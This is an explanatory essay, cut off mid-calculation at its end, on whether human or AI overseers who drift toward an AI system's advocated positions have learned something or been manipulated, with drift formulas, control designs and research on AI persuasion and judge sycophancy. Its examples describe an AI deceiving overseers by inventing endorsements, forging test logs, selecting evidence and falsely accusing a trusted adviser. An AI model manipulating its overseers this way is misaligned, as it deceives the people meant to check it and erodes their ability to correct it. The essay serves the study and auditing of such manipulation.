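# Drift toward AI-advocated positions as evidence of overseer manipulation

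## Overseers, verdicts and the worry about persuasion

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or AI model that judges the work of another AI system. Its verdicts determine what that system may do or affect how the developer trains it. Over time, overseers sometimes move toward the answers that the system has been arguing for. This shift may mean that the overseer has learned something, but it could also be a warning sign that the system has manipulated the overseer.

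A hypothetical reviewer at a software company decides which of an AI system's proposed code changes go live. Each proposal comes with a written argument for it, and when she rejects one, the system answers her objections. She approves 12 of 60 proposals in January and, after reading these arguments every working day, 47 of 60 in June. The approval record alone can't show why the number rose. The proposals may have improved. The explanations may have corrected her misunderstanding of parts of the code, in which case her January rejections were mistaken. Her manager may have asked for faster approvals. Or the system may have found phrases that put her at ease.

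### What overseers do, and why they have to listen

A verdict is the overseer's recorded answer, approval or rating on one question. It is more informative with a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how probable the overseer thinks the answer is. A reviewer whose credence rises from 0.45 to 0.55 may switch from rejection to approval after only a small change in her view, while one whose credence rises from 0.55 to 0.95 has changed her view a great deal but still records "approve".

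Some verdicts decide whether the code goes live. Others feed into training, where the developer rewards a system for output that overseers rate highly. A mistaken verdict does more damage in training, because it makes the system more likely to produce whatever won the approval. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that training on human ratings can teach models to project false confidence and to flatter.

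The overseer may be an AI model, since people are slow and expensive. A model that never changes and has no memory of earlier cases cannot drift over months as the reviewer did. An AI overseer's verdicts can still shift during a long exchange, or between versions if the developer trains it on earlier cases.

An overseer could avoid being persuaded by refusing to read anything the system writes in its own defence. This is sensible for simple work, where she can run the program and see whether it gives the right output. It stops working once the system knows more than she does. Nobody can check a long mathematical proof or a redesign of a large program from the result alone in the time available, and the system's account of what it did is often the best guide to the weak points. An overseer who ignores that account must either reject good work or approve work blindly. She therefore has to read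 the system's explanations, even though they can mislead her.

### Persuasion, insight and manipulation

Persuasion is the neutral term for any change of mind caused by communication. Insight is a change of verdict caused by reasons or evidence that bear on the question. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the overseer or bypassing its reasoning.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use the term for both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) follows them, partly because a person or an AI told to change someone's opinion will probably use a mixture of the two. The broad sense is also practical for studying overseers, because an observer usually knows that someone has changed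 their mind well before knowing how it happened.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Deception and bypassed reasoning cover the first two fairly well, but pressure is harder to fit. A system that resubmits a proposal forty times until the reviewer gives in hides nothing from her, including its aim. This still seems to be manipulation if she gave in because of the repetition and not because of any new reason, though some accounts would draw the line elsewhere.

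Many philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional, but El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output without mentioning intention. They count output as manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This approach is more useful for AI systems, because a system could pick up a manipulative habit just from training that rewarded approval, and an auditor can examine how the habit affects a reviewer without first establishing whether the system intends anything.

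Even so, the line is hard to draw in particular cases. The system might say only true things but leave out facts that count against its proposal. Or it might give a sound argument in terms the overseer cannot follow, and she might approve only because it sounds expert. El-Sayed and colleagues say that unintelligible technical language veers into manipulation masked as rational persuasion. This matters a good deal for oversight because the overseer typically knows less than the system.

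### Why "wrong" and "manipulated" are different findings

Whether a verdict is true is a separate question from whether the overseer reached it by legitimate means. Suppose the system proposes deleting a permission check, claiming it is redundant, and the reviewer approves. There are four possible cases, because the check may or may not be redundant and the reviewer may or may not have reached the decision by legitimate means.

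| | Legitimate means | Illegitimate means |
|---|---|---|
| **True conclusion** | The check is redundant. The system points to a second check that does the same work; the reviewer reads both and approves. | The check is redundant. The system invents an endorsement from a senior engineer, because the reviewer defers to seniority, and she approves. |
| **False conclusion** | A billing program in another department still relies on the check, but neither the system nor the reviewer has any way of knowing it. The system lays out the evidence honestly and she approves. | The check is the only guard on customer records. The system produces a forged test log and she approves. |

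The reviewer in the lower left cell is wrong, and nobody has manipulated her. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example, in which honest argument persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and no one could have known that the child was allergic to an ingredient. By the definition above, the reviewer's change of mind even counts as insight, because the evidence, though incomplete, did bear on the question.

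The upper right cell is the easiest to overlook. Massimo Renzo, one of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that a manipulator may get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. One may well excuse him and still think it would have been better to help her honestly. In oversight there is also a more practical objection. The reviewer was right this time, but her approval no longer depends on the code, and an invented endorsement would work just as well on the next proposal even if that proposal were unsound.

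El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar grid that uses harm where this one uses falsehood. In their grid, the process of manipulation is itself harmful, and either form of persuasion may have harmful outcomes. But true claims can also cause harm, as when accurate diet advice leads to an eating disorder. Truth is the more direct measure for an overseer judging whether an answer is correct.

### Three questions an auditor may be asking

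An auditor examining the reviewer's record might want to know whether the AI caused the change, whether the June verdicts are right, or whether the means were legitimate. People easily confuse these questions because "the AI got to her" suggests an answer to all three.

Finding out whether the AI caused the change requires a comparison. The advocated position is the answer the AI argued for, whether or not it is true. Drift is the net movement of verdicts toward that position, beyond any movement that occurs when the overseer has not been exposed to the AI's arguments. If a colleague who never read those arguments also approves far more in June, the manager's request for speed becomes the likelier explanation. Whether the new verdicts are right depends on the code, and the auditor could in principle check that without knowing anything about the reviewer. To judge how the AI influenced the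 reviewer, the auditor has to look at what it told her and what actually changed her verdicts. A truthful and competent system would also move its overseer toward its positions, so finding that the AI caused the change does not settle whether the verdicts are right or whether the AI used acceptable means.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured the means of influence separately from its effects, and their results show why measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked with the same model when it had a hidden goal but was given no such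 tactics and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what conversation added to a slanted selection of facts.

The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how successful it was at changing either. An auditor who finds manipulative passages in the reviewer's transcripts therefore has evidence about the methods used, but still has to show that those passages produced the approvals.

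### Advisers, judges and answer keys

In ordinary work, an auditor seldom knows for certain which verdicts were right. Experimenters avoid this problem by keeping an answer key that the overseer does not see. For example, they might ask the overseer about a long story that only the advisers have read, then score each verdict against the key.

This research often uses two settings, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the overseer decides whether to accept it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the overseer, whom debate researchers usually call the judge, picks one. Researchers hope that an opponent will expose false claims the judge would otherwise have accepted, and experiments have tested whether this happens.

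In either setting the experimenter may assign sides, which means telling an adviser what answer to defend. A competent adviser that chooses for itself will mostly choose the correct answer, so movement toward its position is nearly the same as movement toward the truth. Assigning sides separates the two, because some advisers must then argue for answers the experimenter knows to be false. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes one such experiment, in which language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular, were better than humans at leading people toward both correct and false answers.

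### How persuasive current systems are

The question would matter less if AI systems argued badly. The most thorough comparison with skilled humans so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford produced it with colleagues at Stanford and the London School of Economics. They released it in June 2026 as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" and have since revised it.

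In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, and a platform matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the shift with that of a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points more than the control. The strongest human group in that first study was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their effect was 8.3 points, and that of the AI systems was 4.6 points larger.

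Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, although it let them practise against the AI, reread their own earlier conversations with scores for how far each had moved the partner, and see what the AI would have written in their place. The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a real £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of it than professional canvassers did. The figure was 10.8 points in the June version, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*.

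More troubling for oversight, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. These are associations across conversations, since accuracy was not randomly assigned. Still, if reviewers are no better at screening claims than these participants were, false arguments may persuade them about as well as true ones.

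It is unclear how far the results apply to overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors among the people an AI with misaligned objectives (goals its developers did not intend) might try to influence, but they tested members of the public on policy opinions. Random matching provides firm evidence about what caused changes in opinion, but we can't tell from the experiments whether people ended up closer to the truth, because policy opinions have no answer key.

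The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later. Simon is sceptical for a related reason, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Neither point is very reassuring in the reviewer's case, because her job is to pay attention to the system and she uses it again the next morning. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that future work has to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

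Argument presumably has limits. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them, but not that 1+1=3. Much of what overseers judge is well within those limits. It is ordinary to believe that a permission check is redundant, and a busy reviewer may have little evidence besides the system's own claim.

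## How drift toward an AI's position is measured

To measure drift, an auditor needs the overseer's verdicts from before and after exposure to the AI's arguments, and a record of which side the AI took on each question. The auditor also needs to know how far the verdicts would have moved without those arguments, which is usually the hardest of these to find out.

### The calculation

Suppose an auditor sets up a trial with the software reviewer. She approves or rejects 400 proposed changes from the code alone, and the auditor records her decisions. The AI system then writes an argument about each change, arguing for approval of some and rejection of others. The auditor records which side each argument takes, picks 200 of the changes at random, and shows the reviewer only the arguments about those. Two weeks later she judges all 400 again.

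The system writes 200 arguments that nobody will read, so that the control verdicts also have an advocated position. Without one, the auditor couldn't tell whether a changed control verdict had moved toward the AI's side or away from it.

Let T be the number of verdicts that moved toward the advocated position, A the number that moved away from it, and N the total in the group. Then:

Drift = (T − A) / N for exposed verdicts − (T − A) / N for control verdicts

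In this invented trial, 45 of the 200 exposed verdicts moved toward the AI's side and 15 moved away, a net movement of 30 verdicts, or 15 percentage points. Among the 200 controls, 11 moved toward it and 9 moved away, a net movement of 1 point. The drift is the difference, 14 points. Because the arguments the reviewer read were assigned at random, this is good evidence that reading them caused the movement. The size of the effect is less certain. If the verdicts are independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.5 to 22.5 points.

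Research on AI judges often reports a flip rate instead, which is the share of verdicts that changed in any direction. Here it would be 30% for the exposed verdicts and 10% for the controls. The 20-point difference is larger than the drift because it counts the 15 verdicts that moved against the AI as if they had moved toward it.

### Movement that only looks like persuasion

Overseers contradict themselves even when nobody argues with them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks, each with two responses, and asked each model 50 times per task which response was better. On average, 13.6% of the answers went against the model's own majority answer, and on 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. The test was hard because the paired responses were deliberately close in quality. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in their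 output, lowered the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found rates from 0.13% to 9.7% among four judges at temperature zero.

People's judgments are no steadier when they repeat a task. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that when participants rated the same six moral dilemmas 6 to 8 days apart, an average of 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, a very small sample.

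Random changes in the overseer's verdicts have little effect on a net count if they go toward the AI as often as away from it. But if the AI always argues against the overseer's current verdict, every change counts as movement toward the AI. If the overseer flips 10% of 200 verdicts at random, 20 move toward the AI and none move away, which looks like 10 percentage points of persuasion. Having the AI argue for the overseer's existing answer on half the questions corrects this. The same random flips then move 10 verdicts toward the AI and 10 away on average, for a net movement of zero.

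Controls scored by the same rule would also show 10 points of apparent drift, so subtracting them would remove the error. This works only if the AI's intervention doesn't change the rate of random flips. If being challenged makes the overseer flip 25% of its verdicts in no particular direction, subtraction still leaves 15 points of apparent drift. Balancing the sides brings the apparent drift to zero in that case too.

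In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a language model. The model argued against each person's initial position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the person started between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. Participants who received no warning moved an average of 8.42 points in the direction the model argued, but Orchinik and Rand caution that this is not a clean estimate of persuasion. They were testing whether a warning that AI can mislead would reduce the movement, and it did, by 48.1%. That comparison is sound because the same rule set the model's direction for people with and without the warning. If some of the 8.42 points would have occurred without persuasion, the warning removed a larger share of the persuasion itself.

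Part of those 8.42 points could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme first measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, where two readings minutes apart rarely match and an unusually high one will probably be followed by a lower one. The same could happen with the reviewer's record from January. If she reconsidered all 60 proposals and flipped 10% of her verdicts at random, about five of the 48 rejections would become approvals and about one of the 12 approvals would become a rejection. Her record would move about 6 points toward a system that always argues for approval, even if she had never read anything it wrote.

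A control group chosen in the same way shows how much reported belief would fall without the AI's arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) recruited people whose belief in a conspiracy theory was at or above the midpoint of the scale, then had an AI argue against the theory. These people might well have reported weaker belief the second time anyway. But controls who met the same entry criterion and talked with the AI about something unrelated dropped by only 1.40 points.

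Controls are not always enough to show that a model changed its answer out of deference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short exchanges in which a model answers a question and a user then pushes back with one scripted line. Their control was the same exchange with that line deleted. In some replays, they inserted an answer that the model had given in only a minority of its attempts. In nine of ten models, mild pushback then raised the rate of return to the usual answer by between 32.5 and 76.8 percentage points. The wording of the line hardly mattered. Huang and Zhang conclude that these flips mostly reflect the model's return to its usual answers rather than deference to the user.

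The questions may also change between the two measurements. The reviewer's June proposals may be better than her January ones, and even a change of wording can affect the result. When Yagubyan rephrased the judging instructions without altering their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in SycEval, a benchmark for how often models abandon correct answers under pushback. SycEval had reported that models yield more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. But in its milder objections, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. Naming one raised the share of replies matching the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, and once both versions named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five conditions tested.

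*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of old questions, already labelled by people, into the judge's ordinary work. Since those questions never change, a shift in how the judge scores them must come from the judge. In tests, this method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. An auditor could also slip some January proposals into the reviewer's June workload, preferably disguised so that she doesn't recognise them. If she scored them differently, that would show that she had changed, but the auditor would still have to find out why.

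### Challenging AI judges after they have decided

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, show that measured drift depends heavily on which side the challenger takes. They selected 100 prompts, each with two existing responses, from the chatbot benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, run at temperature zero, judged which response was better and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also had human raters' preferences for 86 of the pairs.

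They then followed up with each judge. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. Other follow-ups challenged the verdict and favoured one of the two responses. Some of these only expressed doubt, others said that outside experts disagreed, and others gave reasons for the favoured response.

In the main version of the experiment, every challenge favoured the response the judge had just rejected. In a second, counterbalanced version, the researchers chose the favoured response without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported that verdict.

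| | Always against the verdict | Counterbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts reversed, appeals to authority | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people, before challenge | 67% | 63.7% |
| Agreement with people, after appeals to authority | 48% | 60.5% |

By the formula above, the main version shows a drift of about 49 points, because every reversal went toward the challenger's side and neutral reconsideration produced no reversals. In the counterbalanced version the drift is about −2 points, since the judges picked the favoured response 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. The challenges unsettled the judges but did not, on balance, move them toward the favoured response.

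If neutral reconsideration also left every verdict unchanged in the counterbalanced version, the published percentages imply that about 18% of verdicts flipped when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it supported them. It seems the judges often took any challenge as a cue to switch, whatever it recommended. Both the 18% and the main version's 49% describe challenges that opposed the judge's verdict, so counterbalancing cannot account for the whole difference between them. The wording or the sample may also have differed, and the judges' initial agreement with people was not the same in the two versions.

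Accuracy also falls less in the counterbalanced version. Appeals to authority reduced agreement with people by 19 points in the main version and by about 3 in the counterbalanced one, where the other challenges did not reduce it at all. Dutta and Moharir combine reversals and steering into a single robustness score, which is 0.51 for the main version and 0.903 for the counterbalanced one. The score exaggerates the difference between the versions, because each reversal in the main version also counts as steering.

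The amount of drift found also depends on when it is measured. When the researchers put three challenges to the judges in a row, 10.2% of the 59 verdicts differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to authority, and 18.6% after the reasons. In total, 27 verdicts changed at some point, but only 11 still differed at the end, so an auditor who recorded only the final answers would have missed the other 16.

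Dutta and Moharir also found that when judges reversed a verdict, their new justifications had little in common with the old ones. The researchers take this as a sign of rationalisation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because a judge that honestly found a mistake would also need different reasons for the opposite answer.

### Corrections and corruptions

Some reversals are improvements. Dutta and Moharir count a verdict as correct if it matches human preferences, as 68% of the original verdicts did in the main version of the experiment. The judges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their incorrect ones.

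A flip was thus only 1.2 times as likely when the original verdict was wrong (54%) as when it was right (45%). This figure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. A value near 1 means that the observation barely distinguishes them. An auditor would put the chance that a given verdict was wrong at 32% before seeing any flip, and at only about 36% after learning that the judge had flipped it. The other 64% of flips replaced a correct verdict with an incorrect one, because more than twice as many of the original verdicts were right as wrong. With only 86 labelled pairs, even the gap between the two flip rates is uncertain.

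Some judges may be much better than others at changing their minds only when they are wrong. Huang and Zhang gave several models an arithmetic task with known answers and had a user state the opposite opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51.1 points, usually after visibly redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new work. On this task, a flip by Sonnet 4.6 is therefore good evidence of a correction, while the same flip by Haiku 4.5 is slight evidence of the opposite. An auditor has to test an overseer on questions with known answers before reading much into its changes of mind elsewhere.

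### Earlier snapshots as a baseline

A developer who saved a snapshot of an AI overseer in January can run it in June on the June questions, asking each one as many times as necessary. The snapshot has no memory of anything that happened after it was saved, so its answers provide a baseline. A human reviewer can't return to the state she was in before she started reading the system's arguments, and if the auditor repeats an old question, she may remember her answer and stick to it. The auditor has to rely on substitutes, such as answers from colleagues who haven't read the arguments or, as in the trial above, the reviewer's own answers when arguments are withheld at random.

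Snapshots also have problems, especially when another company hosts the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judges that each pick the best 30% of a pool. The selections differed by 27.3% between versions, but two runs of the newer version differed by 18.2%. Anyone who ran each version only once could easily have mistaken ordinary variation between runs for a change in the judge's standards.

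A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model whose answers changed between June and August under the same identifier. One component of the bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single average might have hidden the change. Model versions can become unavailable too. Of the four models in the first round of *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), only one was still available under the same name for the second, and Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when the platform withdrew an older Gemini model. A developer who wants a dependable baseline should keep the model itself, with its instructions and settings, rather than just its name.

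Even perfect snapshots of an overseer can't show why its positions changed. If the developer retrained the overseer between January and June, the difference between the two versions reflects all the training data, including cases in which no AI argued for a position. To isolate the effect of the arguments, the developer could train a second copy of the January model on the same cases with the arguments removed. Drift within a long conversation is easier to study, because the developer can rerun the conversation without the AI's arguments, as Huang and Zhang did when they deleted the user's pushback.

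### Why credences are more informative

A yes-or-no answer hides most small changes in position and exaggerates a few. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, an average of 49% of participants changed their rating between the two sessions, but only 14% crossed the midpoint, so a record of yes-or-no answers would have missed most of the changes. The exaggeration appears in Yagubyan's experiment, where judges regularly picked a winner between two responses even though the scores they gave separately differed by an average of only 0.19 or 0.36 on a ten-point scale.

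Medical statisticians have long warned against splitting a continuous measurement into two categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that converting a measurement into categories discards information, and that the loss is greatest with only two. *Checking assumptions* gives an example in which splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as throwing away 36% of the data. If the loss were similar in the reviewer's trial, her 200 exposed verdicts would provide about as much statistical power as 128 credences.

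Credences are particularly useful in a balanced design. When the AI argues for the answer the overseer already favours, a yes-or-no verdict can only stay the same or switch to the other answer, so it cannot record movement toward the AI's position. With credences, the auditor calculates the average change in the overseer's credence in the advocated answer and subtracts the average change for the controls.

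Measuring drift from an overseer's stated credences works only if they vary with its real uncertainty. The judges in Dutta and Moharir's experiment always stated a confidence between 70 and 100, even on verdicts they soon reversed. An AI overseer's behaviour can provide a better estimate of its uncertainty. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times and used the split between its answers to measure how settled it was. Mildly worded disagreement had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where at least 4 of the 21 answers differed from the majority than on questions where all 21 were the same. The amount of drift in a sample therefore depends heavily on how many close questions it contains, and an auditor comparing two overseers should check that they found the questions equally difficult.

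An auditor testing a person usually has to rely on stated credences, because the person would notice being asked the same question 21 times. Even rough credences let the auditor apply Bayesian tests of whether the person changed her mind by more than the evidence justified.

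## Why a truthful AI produces the same drift

Random assignment and a good control group can show that an AI's arguments changed an overseer's views, but not that the AI manipulated her, because an honest adviser who knew more than she did would have changed them too. How much the drift should raise an auditor's suspicion depends on how likely it would be with a manipulative AI compared with an honest one.

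Suppose the auditor at the software company starts with a 5% suspicion that the system is manipulating the reviewer, and the only alternative she considers is a truthful system that understands the code better than the reviewer does. Suppose drift is 90% likely if the system is manipulative and 80% likely if it is truthful. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 50 would have a manipulative system, and 45 of those would find drift. Of the 950 with a truthful system, 760 would find drift. Only 45 of the 805 companies that find drift, or 5.6%, have a manipulative system, so the auditor's suspicion should rise from 5% to 5.6%.

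The calculation is shorter in odds:

Odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.059

Odds of 0.059 to 1 are a probability of 5.6%. Finding drift hardly changes the auditor's estimate because the likelihood ratio, 1.125, is so close to 1. Finding no drift would change it more. That result is 10% likely under manipulation and 20% likely under honesty, so it would halve the prior odds and lower the estimated probability of manipulation to 2.6%.

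After the first month or two, the auditor learns very little from further drift, because the months are not independent evidence. A truthful system that taught the reviewer something in January will probably do so again in February for the same reason. If the months were independent, ten months of drift would multiply the odds of manipulation by 3.2 and raise its probability to about 15%.

### What would make the ratio larger

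The auditor needs an observation that a truthful system would rarely produce. The auditor could look at questions where the reviewer had nothing to learn, such as small changes she could test herself. If a truthful system had only a 10% chance of moving her toward its position on these questions, and a manipulative one still had a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a 5% suspicion of manipulation would rise to 32%.

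The auditor could also ask independent engineers to recheck the verdicts that changed. Suppose they find that most went from right to wrong. This result has a 60% chance if the system is manipulative and a 3% chance if it is truthful, so the likelihood ratio is 20 and the probability of manipulation rises to 51%. This check would miss a system that invents endorsements for changes that happen to be sound.

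These figures are all based on the assumption that a manipulative system manipulates often. A system that is deceptive about only one of 60 proposals would produce almost the same total drift as an honest system, so the ratio for total drift would be even closer to 1.

### The case for treating drift as an alarm

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* focuses on the danger of rare deception. In its main scenario, a politician has learned to listen to an AI because he once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later makes a false accusation against his adviser, it uses the same helpful manner as in all its correct advice. When he asks for evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

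On this view, drift is a warning even when every change so far has been an improvement, because an overseer who has moved steadily toward an AI's positions for good reasons has also become easier for it to mislead. Persuasion may often require no outright lies, just highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence, though the essay presents this as a suspicion it has not strongly justified.

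The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* explains why selection could be effective. A clever arguer wants to sell someone a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. If there are enough such signs to choose from, and the buyer takes each one at face value, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

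The buyer knows that the arguer would have mentioned any favourable sign and kept quiet about the others, so, according to the essay, she shouldn't reason as if she had come across the blue stamp by accident. *Biased information as anti-information* goes further and argues that evidence selected to favour a claim can rationally make a listener less confident in it. If a system always presents its best argument for a code change, and that argument is only that the formatting is tidy, the reviewer should probably become more doubtful of the change.

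So an overseer who allows for selection doesn't have to be misled by it. But to allow for it correctly, she needs some idea of what the system examined and how much it left out, which she usually lacks.

A more practical objection is that this alarm would go off at 805 companies in 1,000 and be false at 760 of them. An unnecessary audit may still be much cheaper than undetected manipulation, but that justifies auditing whether or not there is drift. If an audit costs £10,000 and would prevent £1 million of damage from a manipulative system, it is worthwhile whenever the auditor thinks the chance of manipulation is above 1%. The auditor already put that chance at 5% before anyone measured drift.

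### The case for treating drift as learning

If the reviewer's verdicts never moved toward the system's positions, either the system would have nothing to teach her or she would be failing to learn from it. A developer who penalised systems for causing drift would also train them to be unconvincing when they were right. There is some evidence that people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people moved toward a language model's answer when it was wrong, but moved further when it was right.

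Public policy questions have no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether people who change their minds about them have learned something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens on some proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts. Then they poll the same citizens again. This standard is attractive because people can accept the procedure as fair without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move.

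The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The others, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, covered voting, taxes, benefits, climate and energy. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models. One model was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other five came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI. Three quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest, a control group, talked with it about travel.

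The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points for the general political proposals and 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include some of the variation that normally occurs when people answer the same question twice.

The more important result is that the average change on each proposal was positively correlated with the change in the original poll, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no evidence of this correlation among the people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so using a chatbot or being asked twice does not seem to explain it.

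The polls brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. The standard deviation of opinion, which measures how widely answers are spread, fell by 0.13 points in the polls. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant but not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so this is not enough to conclude that the conversations drove people apart. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but changed by only 0.03 after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views would have, but they did not test this.

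The researchers also caution that similar shifts do not prove similar mechanisms, since a model might move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means. A difference is not always a bad sign either, because a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. They recommend examining each proposal where the model and the poll produce very different shifts, especially if the difference benefits the company that made the model.

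*DeliberationBench* provides limited support for the learning interpretation by showing that AI can considerably influence opinion in roughly the direction that careful discussion would take it. But the models had no assigned positions, so the study did not directly measure drift toward an AI's position. The correlation also depends on averages over many proposals, so a model that followed the polls on 64 of them and steered people on the last would still score well.

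How participants felt about a conversation was a poor guide to how much it had influenced them, which matters for anyone who would simply ask the reviewer whether the system has been honest with her. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, but participants' ratings of them differed a good deal. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities.

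### The case that drift shows nothing without a comparison

A third view is that neither side can support its case with drift alone. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) write that in any single example of a language model's reasoning, it is difficult to tell a justified change of belief from a biased one. The same difficulty applies to the reviewer's record.

The best argument for this view is that intuitive estimates of honest drift are worthless, and the 80% in the example above was made up. To replace it with a measurement, someone has to observe how far a truthful, well-informed adviser moves the same overseer on the same kind of question. Replacing the 90% requires the same observation with a deceptive adviser. Without these measurements, the auditor can't tell whether the likelihood ratio is 1.1 or 11.

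"Shows nothing" is still a slight exaggeration. An auditor may know from long experience that the reviewer is rarely wrong about small changes. A large drift on those would then be suspicious without a new experiment, but only because that experience already provides a comparison.

### What a rational overseer's credences should do

Probability theory provides a comparison that doesn't require a second adviser. A rational overseer can't expect an argument to move her credence in a particular direction, however good the argument turns out to be.

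Suppose the reviewer's credence that a code change is safe is 0.40. The system is about to report the result of a test that 90% of safe changes pass and 30% of unsafe ones do. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise her credence to 0.67 and a failure should lower it to 0.09. She can also work out in advance that the chance of a pass is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54. Her expected credence after the report is therefore:

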